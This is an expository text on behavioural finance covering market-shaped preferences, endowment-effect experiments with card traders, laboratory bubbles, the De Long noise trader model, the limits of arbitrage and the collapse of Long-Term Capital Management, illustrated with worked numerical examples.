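Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, found evidence that markets shape preferences. They used markets designed to make honest bids the most profitable. People's valuations still shifted when the experimenters changed the prices people expected, and when different markets gave different price feedback. But Braga and colleagues found little sign that bids moved toward earlier prices, so the influence of prices can't explain every change that comes with experience.

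People can sensibly let a price influence their valuations, since a high price may indicate that a mug, for example, is well made or easy to resell. This reason is weaker for a bet with known odds that nobody can resell.

A trader who values everything at its market price is hard to exploit, and by that standard the market has made her coherent. But her bids are a poor guide to how much she will enjoy what she is bidding for. If many buyers are like her, a high price may persist mainly because earlier prices were high.

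### Card traders and the endowment effect

People often demand more to give up an object than they would have paid to get it. In the usual test of this endowment effect, an experimenter randomly gives some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offers each person a swap. If 70 percent of people prefer the mug, 30 percent of those with mugs and 70 percent of those with chocolate should swap. If the groups are the same size, half of all subjects should swap, whatever their tastes. In Jack Knetsch's 1989 experiment, only about one in ten did.

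The economist John List ran similar tests with people who trade sports cards and memorabilia. *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory* (List, 2004) studied more than 375 people in a working marketplace. Inexperienced consumers showed the endowment effect, while those with intense market experience behaved largely as standard theory predicts. The experienced traders also seemed to avoid the effect with goods they did not usually trade. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) refer to such carry-over as "rationality spillovers." These spillovers matter because people make many important choices outside markets, where nobody corrects them.

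Experience mainly changed the prices people asked for when selling. In another of his studies, List found that more experienced people asked for about $17 less than novices to sell an item but offered only $2 to $4 more to buy one. He links this to evidence that people overestimate how much giving something up will hurt. If that is the reason, trading corrects people's mistaken predictions about their own feelings, which fits Plott's view better than the shaping hypothesis. The swapping tests also fit Plott's view, since a person who exchanges one object for another sees no price to copy.

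These comparisons can't show that experience caused the difference. People who don't mind parting with their possessions may be more likely to become card traders in the first place. To deal with this, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, recruited 60 visitors to a card show near Chicago who made no trades in a typical month. He gave 30 of them about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia in September and again in December, along with a lottery ticket for every trade they made. The other 30 got neither. Which group a visitor joined depended on the hour they came to his table. He tested everyone three times, with different goods each time, and recorded how many swapped:

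| | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 10.0% | 34.5% | 55.2% |
| Not encouraged | 13.3% | 10.7% | 20.7% |

By February, 16 of the 29 people remaining in the first group swapped, compared with 6 of 29 in the second. Standard theory predicts that half would. Only two people had dropped out for good. This is the best evidence here that market experience itself can remove an inconsistency, but List warns that the groups were small and that people rewarded for trading for months may have felt he expected them to trade. A further test could offer some people an object clearly worse than their own. Anyone who had merely picked up a habit of trading would sometimes accept it.

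Another possibility is that experienced traders expect to trade away whatever they receive, so giving it up does not feel like a loss. If so, they might still overvalue a house they expected to keep. Heffetz and List ran an experiment in which the groups differed only in what they expected, and found no evidence that expectations alone could produce any of the endowment effect. That makes this explanation less likely, although it doesn't show what experienced traders have learned.

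### Bubbles in laboratory markets

Trading shares, unlike trading bets or mugs, often requires people to predict what others will pay later. In 1988, Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported experiments with an asset whose value falls on a known schedule. Suppose a share pays an average dividend of $1 in each of ten rounds and is then worthless. To anyone who cares only about the average payout, it is worth $10 before the first dividend, $9 before the second, and $1 before the last.

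Prices in these markets usually start below the share's value, climb far above it, and then crash. Someone who pays $9 with five dividends left can expect only $5 from holding the share, so buying makes sense only if somebody else will pay more. Bubbles still appeared when experimenters allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall) or borrowing to buy, and when they introduced fees or limits on price changes.

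Experience has been more effective. When the same people repeat the market, they usually produce smaller bubbles. Huber and colleagues confirmed this in 2024 in a large experiment with a preregistered analysis. Mispricing was substantially lower the second time, according to *Thar She Blows*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications.

Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008), in *Thar She Blows*, tested whether experienced traders would still avoid bubbles if conditions changed. In 28 new sessions, they took traders whose prices had already converged on the share's value and greatly increased both the cash in the market and the uncertainty of dividends, and bubbles returned. When other groups traded repeatedly under these harder conditions from the start, a slight tendency to form bubbles remained even in the third session. Hussam and colleagues concluded that experience ends bubbles only if conditions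 stay the same and within certain limits.

The traders may have learned how the earlier market behaved without learning to value a share by its remaining dividends. A trader who remembers that the last crash came in round eight will try to sell in round seven. If everyone does this, the crash comes earlier next time, and after enough repetitions the bubble disappears. That memory is little help in a market with more cash and different dividends. But the bubble could also have returned even if some traders understood the share's value, because they might still have bought at a high price if they expected others, with the extra cash, to pay even more.

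### When a few rational traders are enough

Even if experience changes only some traders, the market as a whole may still behave rationally. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, argue that this depends largely on how rational people respond to other people's mistakes. If other farmers plant too much wheat, a farmer who expects the price to fall should plant less, which partly cancels the mistake. Such actions are called strategic substitutes, because it pays to do less when others do more. Prices, however, are often strategic complements. If rival shops charge too much, a rational shop can also charge more, which adds to the mistake.

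A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a cost has fallen, so the new equilibrium price is $10, but half of the shops keep charging the old price of $20. The others respond by charging $10 plus b times the amount by which the average price exceeds $10. If r is the share of rational shops, the market keeps this fraction of the habitual shops' error:

(1 − r)/(1 − rb).

With r = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the fraction is 0.91. The rational shops charge about $18.20, and the average price is $19.10. With r still at 0.5 and b = −0.9, the rational shops charge about $6.90, and the average price falls to $13.45. If b is −2, even a rational minority of 40 percent removes two-thirds of the error.

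Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, found a similar contrast in an experiment on how quickly prices reach a new equilibrium. Prices adjusted extremely quickly when actions were substitutes and very slowly when they were complements. Subjects looked ahead and formed considerably more rational expectations under substitutes, while under complements their expectations followed past prices and changed slowly. The same person may therefore seem much more rational in one market than in another.

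When traders can resell an overpriced share, their purchases can be complements, because even a skeptic has a reason to buy if others are eager to. This may be why a few people who know the share's value can't always stop a bubble.

Markets can also limit errors if people who are wrong stake less money. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, tested this with betting markets, auctions and committees, using 15 standard tasks in which people tend to make mistakes. Participants could choose how strongly to take part. This self-selection greatly reduced some errors but left others unchanged or made them worse. Much of the difference depended on whether people who did well at a task were also more confident. On some tasks they were, but on others confidence was unrelated to performance or negatively related to it.

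Suppose 40 percent of people get a question right and everyone can bet on their own answer. If those who are right bet $9 each and those who are wrong bet $2, three-quarters of the money will be on the right answer. If everyone bets the same amount, that share will be 40 percent. If the people who are wrong are more confident and bet $9 each while the others bet $6, it will be only 31 percent, so the market will do worse than a simple vote.

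## How mistaken traders can earn more than rational ones

Traders who stake more money have more influence on market prices, so if mistaken traders keep losing money, their influence should shrink. Milton Friedman applied this reasoning to currency speculators in another 1953 essay. He argued that speculators who destabilize a market generally lose money, because pushing prices further from their normal level requires buying when the price is high and selling when it is low.

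Suppose wheat would sell for $8 a bushel after the harvest and $12 in spring. A speculator who buys at harvest and sells in spring brings the prices closer together, say to $9 and $11, and earns $2 before storage costs. A speculator who sells at harvest and buys back in spring pushes them further apart, say to $7 and $13, and loses $6. Eugene Fama argued similarly in 1965 that rational share traders bet against mistaken ones, which keeps prices near their proper values and takes the mistaken traders' money.

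Friedman allowed that professionals might make money while "a changing body of amateurs" regularly lost more, but he presumed that this was not the usual case. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1987) quote the passage at the start of *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders*.

Even without amateurs, profitable speculation can make prices less stable. Hart and Kreps (1986), in *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, pointed out that speculators buy when a price is likely to rise, which may not be when it is low. In their example, a commodity normally sells for $10, but in one period out of a hundred a surge in demand raises the price to $1,000. A warning sign precedes every surge, though nine warnings in ten are false. Speculators sensibly stock up at each warning. When the surge doesn't come and there is no new warning, they sell their stocks and the price falls to $9, a drop that would never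 happen without them. Ljungqvist (1993), in *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, found that currency speculators can increase or reduce volatility, depending on whether changes in money growth are lasting or temporary.

These speculators understand the odds perfectly. The selection argument faces a more serious problem if traders who are wrong can also come out ahead.

### A share that only opinion makes risky

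*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) presents a model in which mistaken traders can earn more than rational ones. The model has two assets, and we can suppose that each pays $10 a year forever. Anyone can exchange the safe asset for $100 of goods, or the reverse, at any time, so its price is always $100 and the interest rate r is 10 percent. The other asset is a share in fixed supply. It pays the same dividend, so it should also cost $100.

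Traders live for two periods. They invest when young, then sell their shares to the next generation and spend the money. A fraction μ of them are noise traders, who act on mistaken beliefs as if they were information. They might follow a stockbroker's tip or a pattern in a price chart. Each generation of noise traders overestimates next year's share price by an amount ρₜ, or underestimates it if ρₜ is negative. This error varies at random around an average of ρ* with variance σ². The other traders know the true probability of every outcome. γ measures how much both groups dislike risk.

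Suppose the share costs $85. A rational trader can see that it is cheap but has to sell it next year, when the new noise traders may be gloomier and the price even lower. The risk that a mispricing will grow before it shrinks is called noise-trader risk. It discourages rational traders from betting enough to bring the price back to $100, even though the dividend is certain. It has this effect only if the noise traders share a mood. If each misjudged a different small company, a rational trader could bet against many of them at once and most of the risk would cancel out.

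The share's price is

pₜ = 100 + μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²].

The 100 is the value of the dividends. The next term is the effect of noise traders' mood today, which raises the price when they are more optimistic than usual. The term μρ*/r is the lasting effect of their average optimism. The last term is a discount that compensates owners for the risk that the mood will change.

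Suppose half the traders are noise traders, σ is $2 and γ is 1.5. The discount is then about $24.79. If noise traders overestimate next year's price by $2 on average, their optimism adds $10 to the price, so the share sells for an average of $85.21.

### When optimism pays

If the two groups start with equal wealth, the average return of a noise trader exceeds that of a rational trader by

ρ* − (1 + r)²(ρ*² + σ²)/(2γμσ²).

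De Long and colleagues find four effects in this formula. The first ρ* is the "hold more" effect: optimists own more of the share and so collect more of the reward for its risk. The ρ*² is the "price pressure" effect, since their buying raises the price and reduces that reward. The σ² in the numerator is the "Friedman" effect, the loss from buying most heavily when other noise traders are also buying and the price is high. The denominator contains the "create space" effect. When noise traders are more unpredictable, rational traders are less willing to bet against them, which reduces the damage from the price pressure and Friedman effects.

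In our example, the results are:

| Average overestimate of next year's price | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share price | $75.21 | $80.21 | $85.21 | $90.21 | $95.21 | $100.21 |
| Noise trader's extra return per period | −$0.81 | −$0.01 | +$0.39 | +$0.38 | −$0.03 | −$0.85 |

Only moderate optimists earn more than rational traders. A noise trader whose overestimates average $2 holds about 1.4 shares on average, and a rational trader holds about 0.6. Each share returns $1.48 a year more than the same money in the safe asset, so the extra 0.8 shares bring in about $1.19. The noise trader loses about $0.81 through bad timing, and so finishes just under $0.40 ahead. Noise traders who are pessimistic on average always earn less, because they hold too little of the asset that pays extra.

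The noise traders earn more on average but are worse off, because the extra return doesn't make up for the added risk of their larger holdings, even given their own risk tolerance. In the example, each would need another $1.61 to be as well off as a rational trader. The rational traders choose the portfolio with the highest true expected utility, so any strategy with a higher average return must carry enough extra risk to make it a worse choice.

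Noise traders don't increase the dividends, so the extra money comes from whoever owned the shares when noise traders first appeared. If the price drops from $100 to $85, those owners lose $15 a share, and everyone who buys later gets the same dividend for less.

The example needs implausibly cautious traders. When the market is not optimistic on average, they demand about $2.48 a year to hold a share whose price typically differs from its average by only $0.91. Ordinary caution is enough if dividends are risky too. Suppose the yearly dividend has a standard deviation of $20 and traders are only one three-hundredth as risk-averse. The share's average price is then about $70, and noise traders who overestimate next year's price by $2 earn about $1 more than rational traders. But most of that extra $1 is the usual reward for bearing business risk. De Long and colleagues were more interested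 in the original case, in which noise traders are rewarded for bearing risk they created themselves.

### If newcomers copy whatever earned the most

Higher returns matter for selection if they attract imitators. De Long and colleagues imagine a pension fund choosing a new money manager by recent results. In their model of imitation, a few young traders in each generation switch to whichever strategy earned more in the previous generation, and more of them switch when the difference in returns is larger.

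When dividends are certain, the outcome depends on how many noise traders there are initially. In our example, with an average overestimate of $2, the threshold is about 40 percent of the market. Above that level, noise traders make the share risky enough to deter rational traders, and so earn more, win converts and eventually dominate. Below it, the price becomes steadier, rational traders bet more heavily against the noise traders, and the noise traders almost disappear.

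When dividends are risky, noise traders who are optimistic on average never die out in this way. A few optimists barely affect the price, and they hold more of an asset that pays a premium for its business risk. As they become rarer, their advantage approaches ρ*, or $2 in our example, so they start winning converts again before they disappear.

The result reverses if newcomers judge a strategy by how satisfied its users were after accounting for risk. Bad years then drive away more people than good years attract, and the noise traders' share shrinks toward zero. De Long and colleagues think imitation of returns is more realistic, because investors tend to credit skill for high returns that came from taking more risk. Their case is strongest when newcomers can see only a few years of returns, since a risky strategy can look safe for that long.

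### Patient traders and negative prices

The model depends on rational traders having to sell soon. A trader who lived forever could buy the share for $85 and sell the safe asset short for $100. The share's dividend would always cover the dividend owed on the safe asset, so the trader could keep the $15 for good. De Long and colleagues accept that even one such trader could bring the price to $100. Longer but finite horizons also help, because traders collect more dividends while they wait and have more chances to sell at a good price. De Long and colleagues reply that real professionals often can't wait, since pension funds, for example, may review their managers every three years. Noise-trader risk therefore matters most when a wrong opinion can last about as long as a professional can keep betting against it, or longer.

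A more technical objection is that prices in the model can fall below zero. If we raise σ from $2 to $5 and set average optimism at zero, the average price is about −$55, so owners would pay others to take a share that yields $10 a year. Gabaix (2004), in *14.127 Behavioral Economics. Lecture 11*, notes that the underpricing disappears if prices must be positive.

The share can be underpriced only if its price has no lower limit, so that there is always some chance of an enormous loss. Suppose instead that it could never sell for less than $50. When the price reached $50, a trader could borrow $50 at 10 percent and buy a share. A year later the trader would owe $55 but have a $10 dividend and a share worth at least $50, a certain profit of at least $5. Rational traders would borrow as much as they could to do this, and their buying would raise the price. The same reasoning rules out any minimum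 below $100.

Loewenstein and Willard (2006), in *The Limits of Investor Behavior*, also object to how the model treats the safe asset. The model lets traders convert any amount of it into goods at a fixed price, so its return never changes, however many people want it. In a real economy, a rush out of shares would make safe assets more expensive and lower their return. Loewenstein and Willard show that the two assets must have the same price if the safe interest rate adjusts in this way, or if prices can't be negative and withdrawals of the safe asset are limited. *Limits of Investor Behavior* (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2007) reports that they also found that the original model implicitly allows people to borrow implausibly large amounts.

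An appendix to the 1987 version of the 1990 paper had already partly addressed these objections. It obtains similar results with bounded prices, but it adds risk to the dividends. The objections therefore most weaken the model's most striking claim, that opinion alone can make two assets with identical, certain payouts sell at different prices. They weaken less the claim that optimists can outearn rational traders, because optimists who hold more of a truly risky asset will earn more on average if it pays a premium.

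A higher average return also doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose a strategy multiplies a trader's money by 1.8 in a good year and by 0.4 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The average gain is 10 percent a year, so average wealth after 20 years is 6.7 times the starting amount. But a trader with ten good years and ten bad ones has less than 4 percent of the starting amount left. A few very lucky traders account for the high average. De Long and colleagues acknowledge that noise traders could likewise be almost certain to end up poor even if their expected wealth is high. They can't test this in their model, because each generation starts with new money. They examined long-run wealth separately, in a model where noise traders don't affect prices.

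### What individual investors earn

The model's optimists can do well only if shares are cheap on average. De Long and colleagues saw support for this in US stock returns, which had averaged about 8 percent a year after inflation over some 60 years, compared with about zero for safe bonds. They suggested that American noise traders might therefore have earned more than professionals. But shares may return more than bonds for many reasons, and we can't tell from average returns which investors earned them.

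Brad Barber and Terrance Odean (2000) used brokerage records to measure the returns of 66,465 households with accounts at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9 percent a year, while the average household earned 16.4 percent and those that traded most earned 11.4 percent. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders did about equally well, so the active households earned less mainly because of commissions and other trading costs. The 1990 model doesn't include such costs, and its noise traders lose by buying at the wrong time. A common explanation for so much trading is overconfidence, one of the main types of belief that Barberis (2018) reviews in *Psychology-based Models of Asset Prices and Trading Volume*.

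These households did worse than the market, but the model compares noise traders with rational traders, who may hold fewer shares. A careful investor who kept half of their money in the market and half in a safe asset paying 5 percent would have earned about 11.5 percent a year, roughly the same as the most active households and well below the average household. Overtrading households could therefore end up richer than a careful investor simply because they held more shares while the market was rising quickly. This "hold more" effect would have hurt them in a falling market.

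Some mistakes add risk without raising the average return. De Long and colleagues cite evidence that individual investors often own only one or a few stocks. An investor who puts everything into one airline bears the risk that it will fail. Other investors can avoid that risk by owning many companies, so those who bear it can expect little extra return.

Later studies found heavier losses. In 2009, Barber, Odean and two colleagues used the complete trading records of the Taiwanese stock market to estimate that trading reduced individual investors' combined return by 3.8 percentage points a year. These losses were equivalent to 2.2 percent of Taiwan's GDP, while institutions gained. Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti studied Brazilians who began day trading in stock index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97 percent lost money.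 Day traders close their positions before the market closes each day, so they get little of the long-run premium that households earn by holding shares for years.

Friedman's prediction that mistaken speculators lose money therefore holds up well for people who trade often, and less well for optimists who buy shares and keep them. Heavy losses remove noise traders only if nobody takes their place. De Long and colleagues point out that a steady supply of new ones would keep affecting prices even if nobody copied the old ones. This supply would resemble the changing body of amateurs that Friedman had thought unlikely.

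## Why arbitrage is costly and risky

A single trader who never had to sell could correct the prices in De Long and colleagues' model. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why such traders are scarce. Few people know a market well enough to spot a mispricing, and most of these specialists trade with other people's money.

### A certain profit that requires cash

Textbook arbitrage needs no capital and carries no risk. Shleifer and Vishny compare this with a trade in German government bond futures, which are agreements to buy or sell bonds at a set price on a later date. If identical contracts cost 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt, a trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt is certain to make 5,000 marks by the delivery date.

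The exchanges require deposits, called margin, of 3,000 marks in London and 3,500 in Frankfurt, and they collect losses as prices move. If the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 while the London price stays the same, the trader immediately owes 5,000. A trader who started with 10,000 marks has only 3,500 left after the deposits, which doesn't cover the loss. They have to close the trade and lose half their money, although the trade was certain to pay off if they could have held it. A trader with more cash could wait, or bet more now that the gap has doubled.

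In reality, the two contracts also differed in trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms, so even the final profit was uncertain.

### Arbitrage with other people's money

Shleifer and Vishny's model has three dates. An asset is worth V = 1, and everyone will know this at date 3. Before then, pessimistic noise traders spend only V − S on it, where S measures their pessimism. Arbitrageurs, who know the true value, spend D. There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals total spending:

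p = V − S + D.

At date 1, the noise traders' pessimism is 0.3 and the arbitrageurs have 0.2 to invest. If they invest it all, the price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. At date 2, the noise traders may recognize the true value, which would return the price to 1. Otherwise their pessimism deepens to 0.4.

The arbitrageurs' funds come from investors who can't evaluate the trade and judge it by its returns. If the arbitrageurs were fully invested, their funds at date 2 are

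F₂ = F₁ × [1 + a(p₂/p₁ − 1)],

where a measures how strongly investors react. With a = 1, funds shrink only by the loss itself. Shleifer and Vishny's example uses a = 1.2, so investors withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost.

A lower price reduces the arbitrageurs' funds, which lowers the price further. Solving the two equations together gives a price of 0.764 and funds of 0.164. Anyone who buys at that price is certain to earn 31 percent by date 3, compared with 11 percent for someone who bought at 0.9. Yet the arbitrageurs have to sell, and their share of the asset falls from 22.2 to 21.4 percent.

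Most of the damage in this example comes from losses that the arbitrageurs can't replace. If they could restore their funds to 0.2, the price would be 0.8. The withdrawals themselves lower it only from 0.771 to 0.764, but more nervous investors would do much more harm:

| Investors' reaction (a) | Price at date 2 | Arbitrageurs' funds | Share of the asset they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.171 | 22.2% |
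| 1.2 | 0.764 | 0.164 | 21.4% |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the price is the same as if there were no arbitrageurs.

Arbitrageurs can protect themselves by keeping some cash at date 1. With a = 1.2, they invest everything only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below about 35 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, they invest 0.174. The price then starts at 0.874 instead of 0.9, but falls only to 0.777 if pessimism deepens.

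This is consistent with Friedman's claim that successful speculators stabilize prices on average. These arbitrageurs make money on average, but they lose it when prices are furthest from true value, which is when arbitrage is most needed. Even then, their trading keeps prices closer to true value. Without it, the price would be 0.7 at date 1 and 0.6 after pessimism deepened. Emmons and Schmid (2002), in *Asset Mispricing, Arbitrage, and Volatility*, changed the model so that arbitrageurs earn fees like those of real fund managers and keep their own money invested. They found that arbitrage reduced both mispricing and volatility, even in a crisis.

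Something like the model's bad case happened to US bank shares in 1990 and 1991. According to Shleifer and Vishny, many funds that specialized in cheap shares bought bank shares as they fell. The shares kept falling, the funds lost most of their money under management, and their forced sales pushed prices down further. Bank shares later did very well, but many of the funds did not last long enough to benefit.

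Forced selling seems to move prices more generally. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, describe a study by Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford of shares sold by mutual funds that faced heavy withdrawals. The shares fell about 8 percent more than expected over two quarters and regained about 6 percent in the following year.

### Why sensible investors withdraw

The investors in the model are fully rational, yet they withdraw money when the expected return is highest. They do so because they can't tell whether a manager lost money because an underpriced asset became even cheaper or because the manager is unskilled.

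Suppose half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers lose money in 30 percent of years and unskilled ones in 60 percent, so after a loss the chance that a manager is skilled drops to one in three. Suppose also that a skilled manager who has just lost money will earn 20 percent next year, because the bargains have improved, while an unskilled one will lose 10 percent. An investor who stays earns nothing on average. Moving to a safe asset that pays 5 percent is the right decision, even though it withdraws money from some managers with excellent opportunities.

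A skilled manager could offer to cover any further losses. But a manager who has just lost money may not be able to afford this, and Shleifer and Vishny think unskilled managers would often find it worthwhile to make the same offer.

Fund managers compete on their recent results, but a manager who is right about an asset's value can do worse for several years than one who is wrong. This is a serious problem for the argument that competition removes mistaken traders.

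### Bets without a perfect hedge

In the model, the asset's true value never changes. Most real trades also carry fundamental risk, which is the risk that the true value will change. Suppose a trader correctly judges that an airline's shares are worth $50, buys them at $40, and bets against a rival airline to protect against a rise in fuel prices. Then a strike at the first airline reduces the true value of its shares to $35. The trader loses money even though the original judgment was right.

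Someone with hundreds of unrelated bets could ignore such accidents, but Shleifer and Vishny argue that arbitrageurs usually specialize in a few assets. Volatility caused by noise traders doesn't have to deter them. If a market is twice as volatile because its mispricings are twice as large, a trader can invest half as much and get the same expected profit for the same risk. Fundamental risk, however, adds volatility without adding profit. That may be why hedge funds, private funds that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices, were concentrated in bond and currency markets in the 1990s. Traders can estimate the value of a government bond much more precisely than the value of an airline.

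### Betting against an expensive share

Anyone with cash can buy an underpriced share, but profiting from an overpriced one usually requires short selling. The trader has to find an owner who will lend the share, sell it and buy it back later, while paying a lending fee and posting collateral. If a share is 20 percent overpriced and the price takes two years to correct, a fee of 12 percent a year would consume the whole gain. The owner may also ask for the share back before the price falls.

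Short positions also become riskier as they lose money, because they grow. If a trader shorts a share at $100 and it rises to $200, the trader has lost $100, the position is twice as large, and there is no limit to further losses. A losing long position shrinks, so a trader who bought the share at $100 can lose only another $50 after it falls to $50.

In 1977, Edward Miller argued that limits on short selling cause overpricing when investors disagree. Suppose 100 investors can each own one share, but only 20 shares exist. The investors' estimates of a share's value are spread evenly from $10 to $30, and the average estimate, $20, is correct. If nobody can sell short, the 20 most optimistic investors own all the shares and the price is about $26. If the estimates range from $5 to $35, the average is still $20 but the price rises to $29. More disagreement raises the price because the pessimists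 can only decline to buy.

If each pessimist in the original example could short one share, the price would be about $18. Sixty investors would then own the 20 original shares and the 40 that the others had borrowed and sold.

Miller's optimists don't consider why so many other people refuse to buy. Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia showed in 1987 that rational traders who know about the limits on short selling will take into account that some pessimists can't sell. Prices then adjust to bad news more slowly but aren't too high on average. The overpricing Miller described therefore requires both limits on short selling and buyers who trust their own estimates too much.

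### Waiting for other traders to sell

Even arbitrageurs with enough money to correct a price may decide not to. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, point out that a trader who acts alone may have to wait a long time for others to join in. They call this synchronization risk. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, apply the idea to a bubble that bursts once enough arbitrageurs have sold.

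In their model, the price starts to exceed the shares' true value at an unknown time. Arbitrageurs then notice one after another, and none can tell whether they are among the first or the last. They know the bubble will eventually burst, but until then the shares rise faster than a safe investment. An arbitrageur should keep them as long as

h < (g − r)/β,

where h is the chance per period that the bubble bursts, g the growth rate of the price, r the safe interest rate, and β the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy. If the shares gain 2 percentage points a month more than a safe investment, and a crash would destroy 40 percent of their price, it pays to stay until the monthly risk of a crash reaches 5 percent.

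In standard theory, such a bubble can't start, because traders who know the latest date at which it could burst will each try to sell before the others, bringing the crash forward until there is no bubble left. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, this process stops before the bubble is gone. An earlier crash is smaller because the price has had less time to rise, so traders have less reason to rush to sell. If they disagree enough about timing, they never burst the bubble themselves, and it lasts until it reaches its maximum size.

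Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, looked for this behavior in the holdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. When technology shares peaked in March 2000, the managers had 31 percent of their stock holdings in the most expensive technology shares, compared with 21 percent for the market as a whole. The funds' returns suggest that the managers didn't offset this exposure with short positions.

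The managers don't seem to have been fooled. They tended to sell individual technology shares before prices fell, and a portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5 percent a quarter. Limits on short selling could explain why they didn't bet against the bubble, but not why they bought into it. Brunnermeier and Nagel call their study mainly descriptive, and it can't show that the managers were waiting for each other. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) adds some support by finding that institutions of many kinds sold when the market turned in March 2000, while individuals bought more.

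Both riding the bubble and avoiding it could end badly. Tiger Management, the large manager with the least exposure to technology shares, closed too early to benefit from the crash. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew technology shares were overpriced but held them too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. He resigned in April 2000.

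### Interest rate gaps that banks leave open

Some price gaps persist even though nobody is mistaken about value. Covered interest parity is the rule that lending dollars directly should earn the same return as exchanging them for another currency, lending that currency, and converting the proceeds back at a rate agreed in advance.

Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen, and one-year interest rates are 5 percent in dollars and 1 percent in yen. A bank that changes $100 into yen and lends them will have 10,100 yen after a year. If it agreed at the start to change them back at 96.19 yen per dollar, it will get $105, the same as from lending the dollars. If the agreed rate is 95.92, it will get $105.30. The bank could then borrow the original $100 at 5 percent, repay $105 and keep 30 cents.

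Before the 2008 financial crisis, such gaps between major currencies were usually tiny. Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan reported in 2018 that they had since become persistent. The gaps averaged roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year between 2010 and 2016, and neither default risk nor trading costs explained them. They widened sharply again in March 2020, until the Federal Reserve supplied dollars through foreign central banks.

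A likely reason is that banks now need more of their shareholders' money to support even very safe trades. Suppose a bank must fund $5 of every $100 in assets with shareholders' money, and shareholders want a 12 percent return while lenders accept 5 percent. The trade then costs the bank an extra 35 cents per $100, so it isn't worth making if it earns only 30 cents before that cost. Du and her colleagues found larger gaps for contracts that would appear in banks' end-of-quarter reports, which is hard to explain unless balance sheets matter.

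### The failure of Long-Term Capital Management

The bond trader John Meriwether founded the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. Many of its trades were close to textbook arbitrage. It bought bonds that seemed cheap, sold similar ones that seemed expensive, and waited for the prices to converge. The price gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile.

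Suppose a fund has $4 of capital. It buys an old government bond for $99 and shorts a nearly identical new one at $100. If the prices converge, it earns $1, or 25 percent of its capital. But if the gap first widens to $3, the fund loses $2, and its assets rise from about 25 to almost 50 times its capital. To get back to 25 times, it has to close half the position. When the prices finally converge, the remaining half earns $1.50, and the fund ends with $3.50 instead of the $5 it would have had if it had been able to keep the whole position.

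LTCM's own figures followed a similar path. According to a 1999 report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of US regulators, the fund began 1998 with about $4.8 billion in capital and more than $25 of assets for each dollar of capital. In August, Russia defaulted on some of its debt, and investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets. LTCM had expected certain price gaps to narrow, but they widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, which left it with $2.3 billion in capital and over $125 billion in assets, or more than $50 of assets for each dollar of capital.

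Meriwether asked investors for more money in early September, but few would provide it. Other firms with similar positions were selling too. On September 23, in a deal that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helped arrange, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund in exchange for 90 percent of it. They gradually closed its positions and got their money back with a small profit.

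LTCM's failure supports Shleifer and Vishny's argument that capital can disappear when opportunities are best, although the pressure came from the fund's debt. Its investors had agreed to leave their money in the fund for years, so mass withdrawals did not cause the failure. Shleifer and Vishny had warned that lenders could force sales as readily as investors could, since lenders often demand repayment when collateral loses value.

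LTCM also misjudged its risks, because trades that looked unrelated in normal times lost money together in a crisis. The fund could have survived with less debt. Some of the price gaps may not have been mistakes. Investors who may suddenly need cash will pay more for bonds that are easy to sell, so part of LTCM's profit was payment for holding bonds that were harder to sell. Scholes, whom Emmons and Schmid cite, later described the fund as a supplier of liquidity whose failure made the crisis worse.

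### Why some mispricing has to remain

Prices can't be perfectly accurate even if arbitrageurs have unlimited money. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in 1980. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would pay for research. But without research, prices couldn't reflect what it would have revealed, and it would become profitable again. In their model, the market settles where research is just worth its cost. If c is that cost and a measures aversion to risk, this happens when

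(variance of the asset's payoff given only its price) / (variance given the research) = e^(2ac).

With ac = 0.1, traders who rely on the price face about 22 percent more variance than those who pay for the research. Better-informed traders therefore earn more before costs, but only enough to make the research worthwhile. This can explain some mispricing in assets that are hard to value, but not the gaps in covered interest parity, which anyone can calculate from published rates.

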